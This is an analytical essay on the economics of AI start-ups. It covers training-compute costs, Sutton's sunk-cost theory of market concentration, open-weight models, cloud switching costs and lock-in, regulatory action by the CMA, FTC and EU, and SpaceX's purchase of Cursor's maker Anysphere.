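The median US seed round is $3.0 million. Spent entirely on renting H100s at $2.95 an hour each, it would pay for about 1.5×10^24 operations. OpenAI used about 3×10^23 to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a start-up could now repeat that run for roughly $640,000. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $205 million, or 68 seed rounds. To finish it in 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 H100s at once. Companies that want clusters of this size mostly sign contracts for four or five years, often before the data centre opens.

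Besides renting computing for the final training run, a company must pay for experiments on smaller models, large runs that fail, staff, data, and running the finished model for customers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, three developers that disclosed enough about their finances or had them leaked. Computing of all kinds made up 57% to 70% of their spending in 2025, according to *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which summarises the results. For each dollar of computing, they spent another 43 to 75 cents on staff and everything else. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion that year, including $6.8 billion on computing, though the estimate rests on projections made before the year was over.

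Final training runs have turned out smaller than many outsiders thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal from OpenAI that AI companies should agree on limits to their models. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

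In reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Other companies may also train on a larger scale. Our World in Data (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4×10^26 operations, the most for any model so far. At $2.95 an hour, that would cost $1.9 billion. But about half of the models in Epoch's database have no estimate, and Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to be wary of the estimates for the rest.

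Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to algorithmic progress, methods that get more from the same number of operations. Some of this progress comes after the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies' tests were not identical, so small differences mean little.

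Better methods make training cheaper only for a start-up that knows them. If a method cuts the operations needed for a certain ability to a third, a $205 million run becomes a $68 million one. But finding such methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). A run of 10^26 operations at the November price would have been about 2% of that. A start-up that raised $205 million could rent the chips for one such run, but the run would have to succeed the first time, and the start-up would need knowledge that the leading companies spent far more to acquire.

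### Why cheaper computing may not admit more firms

A fall in the cost of training need not let more companies compete at the frontier, for reasons the economist John Sutton set out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them, like the cost of the smallest efficient salt works. Others are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend to make their product more attractive, for example on advertising or research. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets had room for more firms, but in those with heavy advertising, such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals, a few firms kept a large share even in very big markets.

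In a simple model, customers spend a total of S on a product, and N equal firms compete by choosing how much to sell. Each firm earns S/N² before subtracting its sunk cost. If the sunk cost is fixed at F, firms enter until S/N² falls to F, so N is the square root of S/F. With S at $16 billion and F at $1 billion, the market has room for four firms. It would have room for twelve if customers spent ten times as much, or for five if F fell by half instead.

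Now let each firm choose the quality of its product, u, at a sunk cost of c × u^β. Here c depends on the price of inputs such as chip time, and β on how steeply the cost of quality rises. If β is 4.5, a product that is 1% better costs about 4.5% more to develop. Customers compare products by quality for the price, so a firm that improves its product takes sales from the others. Firms raise their quality until a further improvement would cost more than it earned, and new firms enter until nobody makes a profit. The number of firms then satisfies

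N + 1/N − 2 = β/2

Neither S nor c appears in this equation, so with β at 4.5 there are four firms, whatever the size of the market and whatever chips cost. If customers spend $160 billion instead of $16 billion, there are still four, but each sinks $10 billion into quality instead of $1 billion, because winning customers is worth ten times as much. If chip time gets 50% cheaper, each firm still spends as much as before, and its product gets about 17% better. Customers gain from this, but a newcomer doesn't, because it has to match the better product.

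Spending on AI has followed this pattern so far. The average H100 rent fell by 58% between late 2023 and March 2026, but the leading companies did not cut their budgets. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that computing is getting cheaper across the industry, but total spending is rising because use is growing even faster. Customers also seem to reward quality, as Sutton's argument requires. SemiAnalysis paid $5 per million tokens when much cheaper models were on sale, because it thought the time saved was worth far more.

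The number of leading companies has stayed small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) lists five at the frontier of computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division. It estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. Renting a million H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour each would cost about $26 billion. This only weakly supports the claim that the number has stayed small, because any list of the companies with the most computing will contain only big spenders. A proper test would track the number of firms and their shares of sales as the market grew.

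Much of the spending is also a variable cost rather than a sunk cost in Sutton's sense. Anthropic needs more chips to answer more requests, but it gets paid for the answers, and a smaller company with fewer customers would need fewer chips. Only spending on research and training works as Sutton described. That share can be large, and at Z.ai computing for research and training made up 58% of spending in the first half of 2025, though the share was smaller at Anthropic and MiniMax.

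Sutton's model also assumes that all buyers rank products on a single scale. In *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) he pointed to industries where they don't, such as flowmeters, which measure the flow of liquids and gases. Different uses need different kinds of meter, so a company that spends heavily on one kind takes few customers from the makers of the others, and many firms can survive. AI could resemble either kind of industry. One general model can write code, translate contracts and read invoices, so a company that improves it can take customers from many specialists at once. But Waybill's customers need a model that is good enough to find overcharges, and once several models can do that, a better one is worth little to them. Sutton's argument applies best to coding and research, where buyers keep finding uses for more capable models.

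The argument does not rule out new leaders either. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups and outgrew most incumbents in this field. But following them now costs much more. In 2023 Anthropic could compete on $433 million of computing a year, which would cover about four days of its spending in late 2026. A newcomer would need either a cheaper method that the leaders lacked or investors willing to fund several years of losses at the leaders' scale.

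### How many companies start, and who gets the money

If applications are cheap to start and frontier models are not, many small companies should enter and a few companies should receive most of the money. The available counts fit this, though few separate AI from other industries. Stanford University's AI Index counted 897 newly funded AI companies in the United States in 2023 and 1,073 in 2024, excluding those that raised very little. The closest figure for the first half of 2026 is 5,674 first venture rounds across all industries.

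Very large rounds took seven-eighths of the money in those six months. If all 5,674 companies had raised the median seed round, the total would have been $17 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's second-quarter round. Waybill can test its idea for $200 and pay a small team for a year or two from a $3 million seed round, so it has little use for more money at that stage, and the large rounds have not necessarily left companies like it short. The concentration is a much greater obstacle for a start-up that wants to train models, because it needs one of the few very large rounds, and a fund that has already put billions into one model company may hesitate to back a competitor.

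Even model companies that raise very large funding rounds rent much of their computing, because data centres are so expensive to build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, with running costs of $0.9 billion a year. Anthropic's $65 billion round would not have covered two of them. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* described bitter rivals forming alliances to get computing power.

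## How far do open tools and open-weight models make up for a lack of capital?

A start-up that cannot pay for a large training run can use an open-weight model that someone else has already trained. Open software, such as Google's TensorFlow or PyTorch, which was originally developed at Facebook, saves it from writing its own code for building and training neural networks. Open data saves it some of the work of collecting training examples.

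Open weights save the most money. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model that Waybill adapts trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the run took about 7×10^23 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. It would cost about $1.5 million at late 2026 rental prices, or half a median seed round. Waybill spends about $2,000 adapting the model. The savings are greater for larger models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $170 million for the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B, one of Meta's open-weight models.

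Open data is less useful to a company like Waybill. Nvidia has published training data for some of its Nemotron models, but freight companies do not publish their invoices. Established AI companies have also collected years of customers' questions and corrections by running their services, and a newcomer cannot easily buy such data.

### Open software and new companies

The broadest evidence that free software brings more start-ups comes from comparing countries. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compares the number of changes that each country's programmers made to projects on GitHub, the most widely used site for open-source code, with the number of new IT companies there the following year. The data cover some 180 countries from 2000 to 2016. Countries with 1% more changes had about 0.2% more new IT companies, after allowing for population,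 income, internet use and education.

That could simply mean that some countries have more programmers, who both write free code and start companies. Wright and colleagues therefore used instruments, or outside influences on open-source work. One was slack time, because programmers have more hours for unpaid projects when growth is weak in a country with a skilled workforce. Another was government policy on open-source software, which 64 countries adopted between 2000 and 2009, often to save public money. With these instruments, the figure rose to about 0.4%.

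Both instruments could affect start-ups by routes other than open-source software. Programmers who lose their jobs in a downturn may also start companies, and a government that promotes open-source software to build up local industry may help start-ups in other ways too. The study also compares different countries rather than the same country over time, because many of the figures changed too little within each country. A lasting difference between countries, such as a culture of founding companies, could therefore explain part of the result. The study concludes that it "cannot reject a causal interpretation", which is a much weaker claim than having shown a causal effect.

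The effect is also smaller than the version in Wright's doctoral dissertation suggests. The average country in the sample had 24 new IT companies a year, so a 0.4% increase is about a tenth of a company. Code changes would have to double to bring roughly four to eight more. The dissertation equates a 1% rise in code changes with 5 to 10 more IT companies per country each year.

Free software did not make up for a shortage of skills. Wright found that it had a clear effect in countries with above-median education, but no effect distinguishable from zero in countries below the median. Founders with good engineers and little money gain most from free tools.

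A 1% rise in open-source code changes also accompanied a 0.1% to 0.3% rise in acquisitions of IT firms. *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025) reports that individual US start-ups active on GitHub were more likely to be bought or to list on a stock market, especially if they held patents. Better companies may both share more code and find buyers more easily, so these findings are only weak evidence that sharing code leads to acquisitions.

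### Who gained from TensorFlow

Google unexpectedly released TensorFlow on 9 November 2015. Free packages for training neural networks already existed, but TensorFlow was simpler and more stable, and it ran on anything from a phone to a large cluster. Many more engineers learned to train such networks. Rock (2022), in *Engineering value*, studied how this affected the market value of firms that already employed AI engineers.

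The argument is that lower wages for engineers benefit firms that already hold useful data. Suppose a retailer has spent years organising its sales data for a project that brings in $1 million a year and needs four engineers at $200,000 each. The project makes an annual profit of $200,000. If more people learn the skill and the going wage falls to $150,000, the profit rises to $400,000 without any new work by the retailer. A firm without the data gains nothing until it has paid to collect some. If investors foresee the fall in wages, the price of the retailer's shares should rise before the retailer hires anybody.

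Rock used LinkedIn profiles to measure AI skills at listed firms other than Google between 2014 and 2017, then compared firms with more and fewer of these skills using the difference-in-differences method. After the release, each additional 1% of AI skills was associated with roughly $7 million to $11 million more market value. The gap opened around the end of 2015, and other technical skills showed no similar jump. Firms with more AI skills did not become more productive over the period, which is consistent with investors expecting engineers to become cheaper rather than reacting to productivity gains already made.

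Growing enthusiasm for AI in those years would have raised the value of the same firms. When Rock adjusted for each firm's earlier market value, the estimate fell but did not disappear. Rock accepts, however, that something other than TensorFlow may have increased the supply of AI engineers at about that time.

The study compares listed firms only with one another, so it cannot show whether start-ups gained more or less than those firms did. But it suggests that a free tool can be very valuable to an established firm that owns assets to use it with. A freight company with ten years of invoices can hire from the larger pool of engineers just as Waybill can.

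### How far open-weight models lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures an open model's lag by finding the earliest closed model that reached its level. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. In June 2026 the leading open model, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

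Other measurements give longer lags. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.3's score in October 2026 was level with those of the best closed models six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag on a broad index of abilities at four months for the first five months of 2026.

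Estimates of the lag differ partly because they test different skills and cover different models, and an average over many skills can hide a weak one. They also differ because some tests are public and others private. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on web pages that contain the answers. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, adds that many improvements in the best closed models don't seem to show up on public benchmarks at all. The estimate of 3.4 months therefore probably understates the lag.

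Estimates of the gap also depend on how it is measured. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted the weeks an open model took to match each leading closed model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the average fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 in early 2025. A single release can also shift the estimate. In the Artificial Analysis scores, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. But in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was narrowest just a month later, when DeepSeek released R1.

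Once an open model reads invoices well enough for Waybill, it hardly matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model could do the job in spring, an open one can probably do it by winter. The lag is a bigger problem for a company selling coding agents, because its customers may not wait six months for the newest abilities.

### Use and savings

Most of what researchers know about the use of open models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Nagle and Yue studied its traffic, just under 1% of the market, from May to September 2025. Open models averaged $0.23 per million tokens and closed ones $1.86, although the open models scored about 90% as well. One reason for the low price is competition between hosts: sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed models still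 accounted for 80% of the tokens and 96% of the spending.

At those prices, processing a million invoices a month would cost Waybill about $7,400 on closed models and $900 on open ones. The difference is $78,000 a year, which is useful to a company funded by a $3 million seed round but is less than half an engineer's salary.

Nagle and Yue then asked what would happen if customers left every closed model for which a cheaper open one scored higher. Average prices would fall by more than 70%, a saving they scaled up to $24.8 billion for the whole market in 2025. The total depends heavily on the assumed size of the market, and other assumptions gave totals from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. The estimate also leaves out switching costs and assumes that benchmark scores fully capture quality, so it is better read as a measure of how much customers pay for reliability, familiarity and whatever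 else the scores miss. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, reports that Nagle accepts switching costs and security worries as sound reasons to stay with a closed model, but not the fear that using an open one makes a company's data public. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

Customers have since shifted much of their use to open models. Taboga estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July. Their traffic still nearly tripled, because the total grew almost eightfold. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's blog post, attributes 69% of the tokens it could classify to open-weight models. Token shares exaggerate the change in spending. If 2025 prices still held, closed models would receive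 78% of spending with the other 31% of tokens.

None of these figures separates start-ups from other customers, and OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models. The figures also exclude anyone who runs a model on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that there are still few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models.

Lindy, a start-up that sells AI assistants, built its product on Anthropic's Claude and later moved all of its traffic to DeepSeek's open-weight models, reportedly saving several million dollars, according to Taboga. At the average prices of 2025, a company would have to process about 1.8 trillion tokens to save $3 million by switching, nearly 40 times what Waybill would use in a year at a million invoices a month. The savings are therefore largest for start-ups that already have many customers, and may not justify the time spent switching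 for one still testing an idea.

### What the download leaves out

A start-up that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, and the best open models need a lot of them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which cost about $900,000 a year to rent. Most start-ups would pay a host by the token instead, but hosts can also run short of capacity. Moonshot itself paused new subscriptions because it could not meet demand for the model. Smaller models are easier to run, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less.

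Kimi K3 was not especially cheap either. It cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million returned, and it used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was twice as fast.

The software analyst firm RedMonk (2026) distinguishes models that are merely open-weight from those under a recognised open-source licence such as Apache or MIT, which lets anyone use, change and resell the work. Other licences can carry conditions. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a company must ask Meta for permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. This condition wouldn't affect Waybill, but it might affect an incumbent thinking of buying Waybill.

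Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, also want contractual guarantees about data and liability, as Taboga points out. A downloaded model comes with none, so the start-up has to give those guarantees itself or pay a host that will.

Every competitor can use the same free model. If Waybill cuts its cost per invoice from 0.7 cents to 0.1, its rivals can do the same, and the saving will tend to go to customers. To keep any of it, Waybill needs something its rivals cannot download, such as a file of disputed invoices or integration with its customers' accounting systems.

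Free models make entry harder for companies that train their own, because those companies have to compete with them. Share prices around Kimi K3's launch are weak evidence of this. Over two days, the Chinese model developers Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax lost 35% and 17% of their value, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but make their money from other businesses, lost about 1% each. Taboga warns that a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran disturbed markets on the same days, but those events do not readily explain why the two model companies fell so much further than the rest.

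### Why companies give models away

The usual explanation is that a company gives away one product to sell more of another. Suppose a customer pays 10 cents for a task, with 6 going to a model company and 4 to a cloud provider. If the cloud provider releases an equally good model for free, the task costs 4 cents. The provider gains if customers then run many more tasks, or if computing is scarce enough that it can raise its price.

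It is unclear whether customers respond that strongly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model with a 10% lower price had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this comparison is between different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it is weak evidence of how use changes when AI prices fall in general. Total use has grown rapidly. OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. We would expect this growth if the argument is right, although better models and coding agents would have raised demand anyway.

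The explanation fits Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon, Google and Alibaba, which rent out computing power. It also fits Google's TensorFlow. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google would gain "if the industry gets smarter", according to Inquirer Technology's *Google strengthens machine learning efforts to define future services*. Rock lists narrower gains, such as cheaper engineers to hire, free improvements from outsiders and more customers for Google's cloud.

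The explanation that developers release open models to sell cloud services is less convincing for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have no large cloud business. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later rewards. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* suggests that Chinese developers have also likely had state support and may have used distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accusation is contested. If closed developers find a way to stop distillation, open models could fall further behind closed ones.

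A sponsor may also stop releasing models once they are good enough to sell. In the theory set out in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an open model improves faster because outsiders contribute to it, but its owner gives up revenue. A developer gains by opening a weak model because it has little revenue to lose, but above a certain quality it does better by keeping the model closed. If that is right, start-ups are most likely to lose a sponsor when its models have become worth building on. Waybill could go on reading invoices with the last version it downloaded, but a start-up whose customers expect the newest abilities would fall further behind each month until it found another sponsor or began paying for a closed model.

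## What does it cost a start-up to depend on a supplier that also competes with it?

Whichever model it uses, Waybill will probably rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all sell their own services for extracting figures from invoices. If Waybill pays for a closed model, the company that trained it may also one day sell its own tool for checking freight bills.

A supplier that competes with its customer can raise its prices once leaving becomes expensive. It can also use its control of prices, chips or information to take the customer's business. Regulators have documented that cloud customers in general find it hard to leave. There is less evidence of suppliers taking business from start-ups, and much of it comes from a few very large deals.

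### What it costs to leave a cloud provider

Suppose Waybill spends $120,000 a year with a cloud provider, and moving to another would take half a year of an engineer's time, or $100,000. If the founders look two years ahead, moving saves money only if the new provider is cheaper by at least

cost of moving ÷ (yearly bill × years) = 100,000 ÷ (120,000 × 2)

or about 42%. Waybill's current provider could therefore charge about 70% more than a rival without losing it.

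Less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year, according to *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) by Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Satisfaction may explain some of this, as many customers praised the quality of what they rented. But Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, which would be harder if customers could easily leave.

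Cloud providers give start-ups credits for free or discounted use, which make it cheaper to begin. If Waybill gets $100,000 in credits, it pays nothing for the first ten months, so a rival provider that charges 20% less can't save it any money during that time. By the time the credits run out, its programmers have built the product around one provider's tools, which is the problem that Impink's founders described.

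A provider gives start-ups credits because it expects to earn the money back from those that survive. Say it gives ten start-ups $100,000 of credits each, and supplying the computing costs it half that, or $500,000 in total. If seven fail and repay nothing, it needs a profit of about $167,000 from each of the other three to break even. The credits therefore shift part of the cost of failure from founders to the provider, and eventually to the surviving start-ups. This should encourage people to start companies, even if the successful ones later pay more than they would like.

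Credits can also help a start-up leave its provider, since $100,000 in credits from a rival would cover Waybill's cost of moving. The CMA concluded that credits were not currently harming competition. It noted that smaller providers could not match the credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that harm could appear later if those credits grew or came to cover more.

Providers usually let customers bring data in for free and charge an "egress fee" to send it out. At an illustrative 8 cents a gigabyte, Waybill would pay $192 to move 12 million invoices of 200 kilobytes each. A start-up with 500,000 gigabytes of video would pay $40,000. The CMA called these fees a key commercial barrier, especially for small customers and those that store a lot of data relative to what they spend.

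A company that uses two clouds at once keeps paying the fee. Suppose the video start-up stores its files with Amazon but trains its models on chips rented elsewhere. Sending out 100,000 gigabytes each month would cost it $8,000 a time. Renting H100s at $2.95 an hour, instead of the $5.97 Amazon charged in October 2026, would save enough to cover the fee if the start-up kept at least four chips busy all month. Egress fees are therefore a modest obstacle for companies that train large models, and a greater one for companies with a lot of data that need few chips.

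For Waybill, the main burden is engineering work. Each provider has its own databases, programming tools and permissions system, which controls which people and programs can open which files. A mistake in the permissions could expose customers' invoices, so someone has to rebuild and test them carefully. Waybill could limit the work by using Kubernetes, free software that runs programs in much the same way on any provider's machines, but it would have to give up some of the ready-made services that save a small team time.

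AI coding agents may make moving to another supplier cheaper. The CMA expects them to reduce the engineering effort "at least to a degree" (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). If they cut Waybill's moving cost to $50,000, a rival supplier would need to be only 21% cheaper.

### Scarce chips and investments with conditions

When chips are scarce, the cost of leaving a provider can also include the rest of a fixed-term contract. If Waybill had to rent a server for a year at about $165,000 and wants to leave after four months, it still owes about $110,000, which is more than it would cost to rewrite its software. Subletting the server would recover the least when rents have fallen, which is also when other providers' offers look most attractive.

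Providers also offer discounts to customers that promise to spend a minimum amount. The CMA found these agreements widespread but not harmful to competition, because other providers could match them and still make a profit. They can still hurt an individual start-up, which has to pay the minimum even if it shrinks after signing.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips that they also need for their own AI products. When chips are short, they have to choose between using them and renting them out, and a start-up that gets none cannot easily tell whether its supplier had run out or preferred to keep them. The 2026 shortage is enough to explain why start-ups were turned away that year, since smaller providers with no competing products had also run out.

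Model companies have accepted much closer ties with cloud providers. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its powers to demand information about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. Together the three cloud providers had invested more than $20 billion. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud. The investors received shares, a claim on revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights.

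Suppose a cloud provider invests $1 billion in a model company on the condition that the company spend $600 million of it on the provider's cloud. If another provider would do the same work for $480 million, the condition costs the model company $120 million. If the investor's costs are 60% of its prices, it spends $360 million to deliver the $600 million of computing. Its $240 million profit reduces the net cost of its shares to $760 million.

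The model company also finds it harder to switch cloud providers. Its contract commits it to spending with the investor, and its engineers adapt their training software to the investor's machines. Amazon and Google design some of their own AI chips, so moving to Nvidia's can mean reworking that software.

FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could raise these switching costs and leave other developers with less access to computing and skilled engineers. According to Tech Monitor, they also warned that cloud partners might gain an advantage from sensitive technical and business information. Such information matters because all three cloud providers also develop AI models. For example, a provider that knows how many chips a developer has booked could guess when that developer's next large model is due.

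The report describes terms and risks, but does not find that anyone broke the law or that a cloud provider misused what it learned. Its data end in September 2024. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a series of articles by the law firm Troutman, called the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain. The two developers have also grown much larger since the report. Anthropic's funding round in the second quarter of 2026 alone was more than three times the total invested in all three partnerships. But Anthropic could use each of its two cloud partners as leverage with the other, and a less sought-after model company may have had to accept worse terms.

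### British and European action on the cloud

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing and storage across Britain and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%. It concluded that competition was not working well. New providers would have to sink large sums into data centres, and egress fees and technical differences made existing customers hard to win. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above a competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not estimate how far prices were above that level.

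The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose voluntary commitments instead. Customers who leave, even for a single service, now have 180 days to move their data out for free, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at Amazon. Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than the cost of the transfer. Amazon's earlier free programme did not cover these customers, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

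These changes would save the video start-up $40,000 if it left, and lower its monthly bill for using two clouds. Waybill would save only $192 and would still have to spend $100,000 on engineering.

Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was sensible and pragmatic. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. But the companies agreed to write the new fee terms into British customers' contracts, so customers can enforce them even though the CMA cannot. Some start-ups are also wary of tougher rules. The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British start-ups, had urged the CMA not to discourage investment in computing capacity, much of which would come from the largest providers.

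By October 2026, AWS and Microsoft had dropped fees for customers who leave and begun linking their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA still wanted them to make logins and permissions easier to manage across clouds, and in November it sent out a questionnaire on permissions and Kubernetes (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). These issues are closer to Waybill's real problem than egress fees are. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation under its newer powers.

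The European Union went further on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. They are the first cloud services to come under that law, and the companies have six months to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites their size, their lead of nearly two decades and technical features that make switching hard. It adds that heavy investment in AI reinforces their position. In 2025 the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds, though it expected AI to matter more in future.

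Under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), gatekeepers must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software offered through the cloud. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But few of the DMA's other duties were written with cloud computing in mind (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*), and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits the sector. Amazon plans to challenge its designation in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). A separate EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027.

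### When the supplier sells a rival product

Easier switching between clouds does little to help a start-up whose model supplier enters its market. Suppose a programmer uses 20 million tokens a month through a start-up's coding tool. At $5 per million, the start-up pays a model company $100 and charges the programmer $120. Producing the tokens costs the model company $40. If the model company then sells a similar tool for $90, it still makes $50 on each programmer, but the start-up would lose $10 by matching the price. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze.

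The model company also makes $10 less each time a programmer switches from the start-up's tool to the model company's, because it was making $60 on that programmer as the start-up's supplier. The low price makes sense if it also attracts programmers who were using other companies' models, or if the model company expects the start-up to switch to another supplier. The model company might also accept a lower profit to deal with programmers directly and learn from how they work.

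The largest cloud providers can also depend on a competitor. Many companies want to run Microsoft's database and server software in the cloud, and Amazon and Google pay Microsoft to offer it. The CMA found that they sometimes paid more for it than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers, and that this weakened them as competitors. In October 2026, the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) provisionally gave Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The final decision is due by February 2027. If the CMA confirms the status, one of its early priorities would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot, which matters to any start-up that sells AI to office workers.

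### The sale of Cursor

Anysphere, founded in 2022, built its coding tool Cursor largely on other companies' models. Its annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) reached about $2.6 billion while its suppliers were selling rival tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Anysphere began training its own models, which is easier to justify at its size. If half its revenue went to model companies, and its own models could do a third of that work at a quarter of the cost, it would save about $325 million a year. That is more than the $205 million it would cost to rent chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. Waybill pays $240,000 a year to have a million invoices a month read, so doing a third of that work at a quarter of the cost would save it only $60,000 a year.

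A company that trains and runs its own models needs a lot of chips. In April 2026 SpaceX, which already owned xAI and had chips to rent out, obtained an option either to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for a partnership. It chose to buy, and the purchase closed on 14 August 2026. Cursor said one benefit of the deal was access to chips.

If SpaceX could only buy Anysphere or pay $10 billion for a partnership, buying cost it $50 billion more, so it must have thought ownership was worth at least that much extra. Under the partnership, Anysphere could have stayed independent, and $10 billion would have rented about 385,000 H100s for a year at $2.95 an hour each. But once Anysphere had granted SpaceX the option to buy it, the decision was up to SpaceX.

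The case shows that a start-up without its own frontier model or data centre can enter a market its suppliers also want and grow very large within four years, despite competition from the suppliers' own tools. SpaceX paid about 23 times annualised revenue for the company, so its dependence on competitors did not deter the buyer.

It is harder to tell from the sale whether a start-up can stay independent. Anysphere may have concluded that it could not get enough chips alone. SpaceX obtained its option during the chip shortage, and two years earlier a company in the same position might have rented what it needed. But the shareholders may also have sold because $60 billion was a very good price. Both explanations could be true, and the sale does not show how much each mattered.

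Revenue is also a poor measure of profit. If Anysphere paid most of its $2.6 billion to model companies, it was much more exposed to them than one would infer from its sales. Cursor is also famous because it succeeded, so a fair test of how suppliers' tools affect start-ups would have to include the coding companies that lost their customers to those tools, or never found investors because of them.

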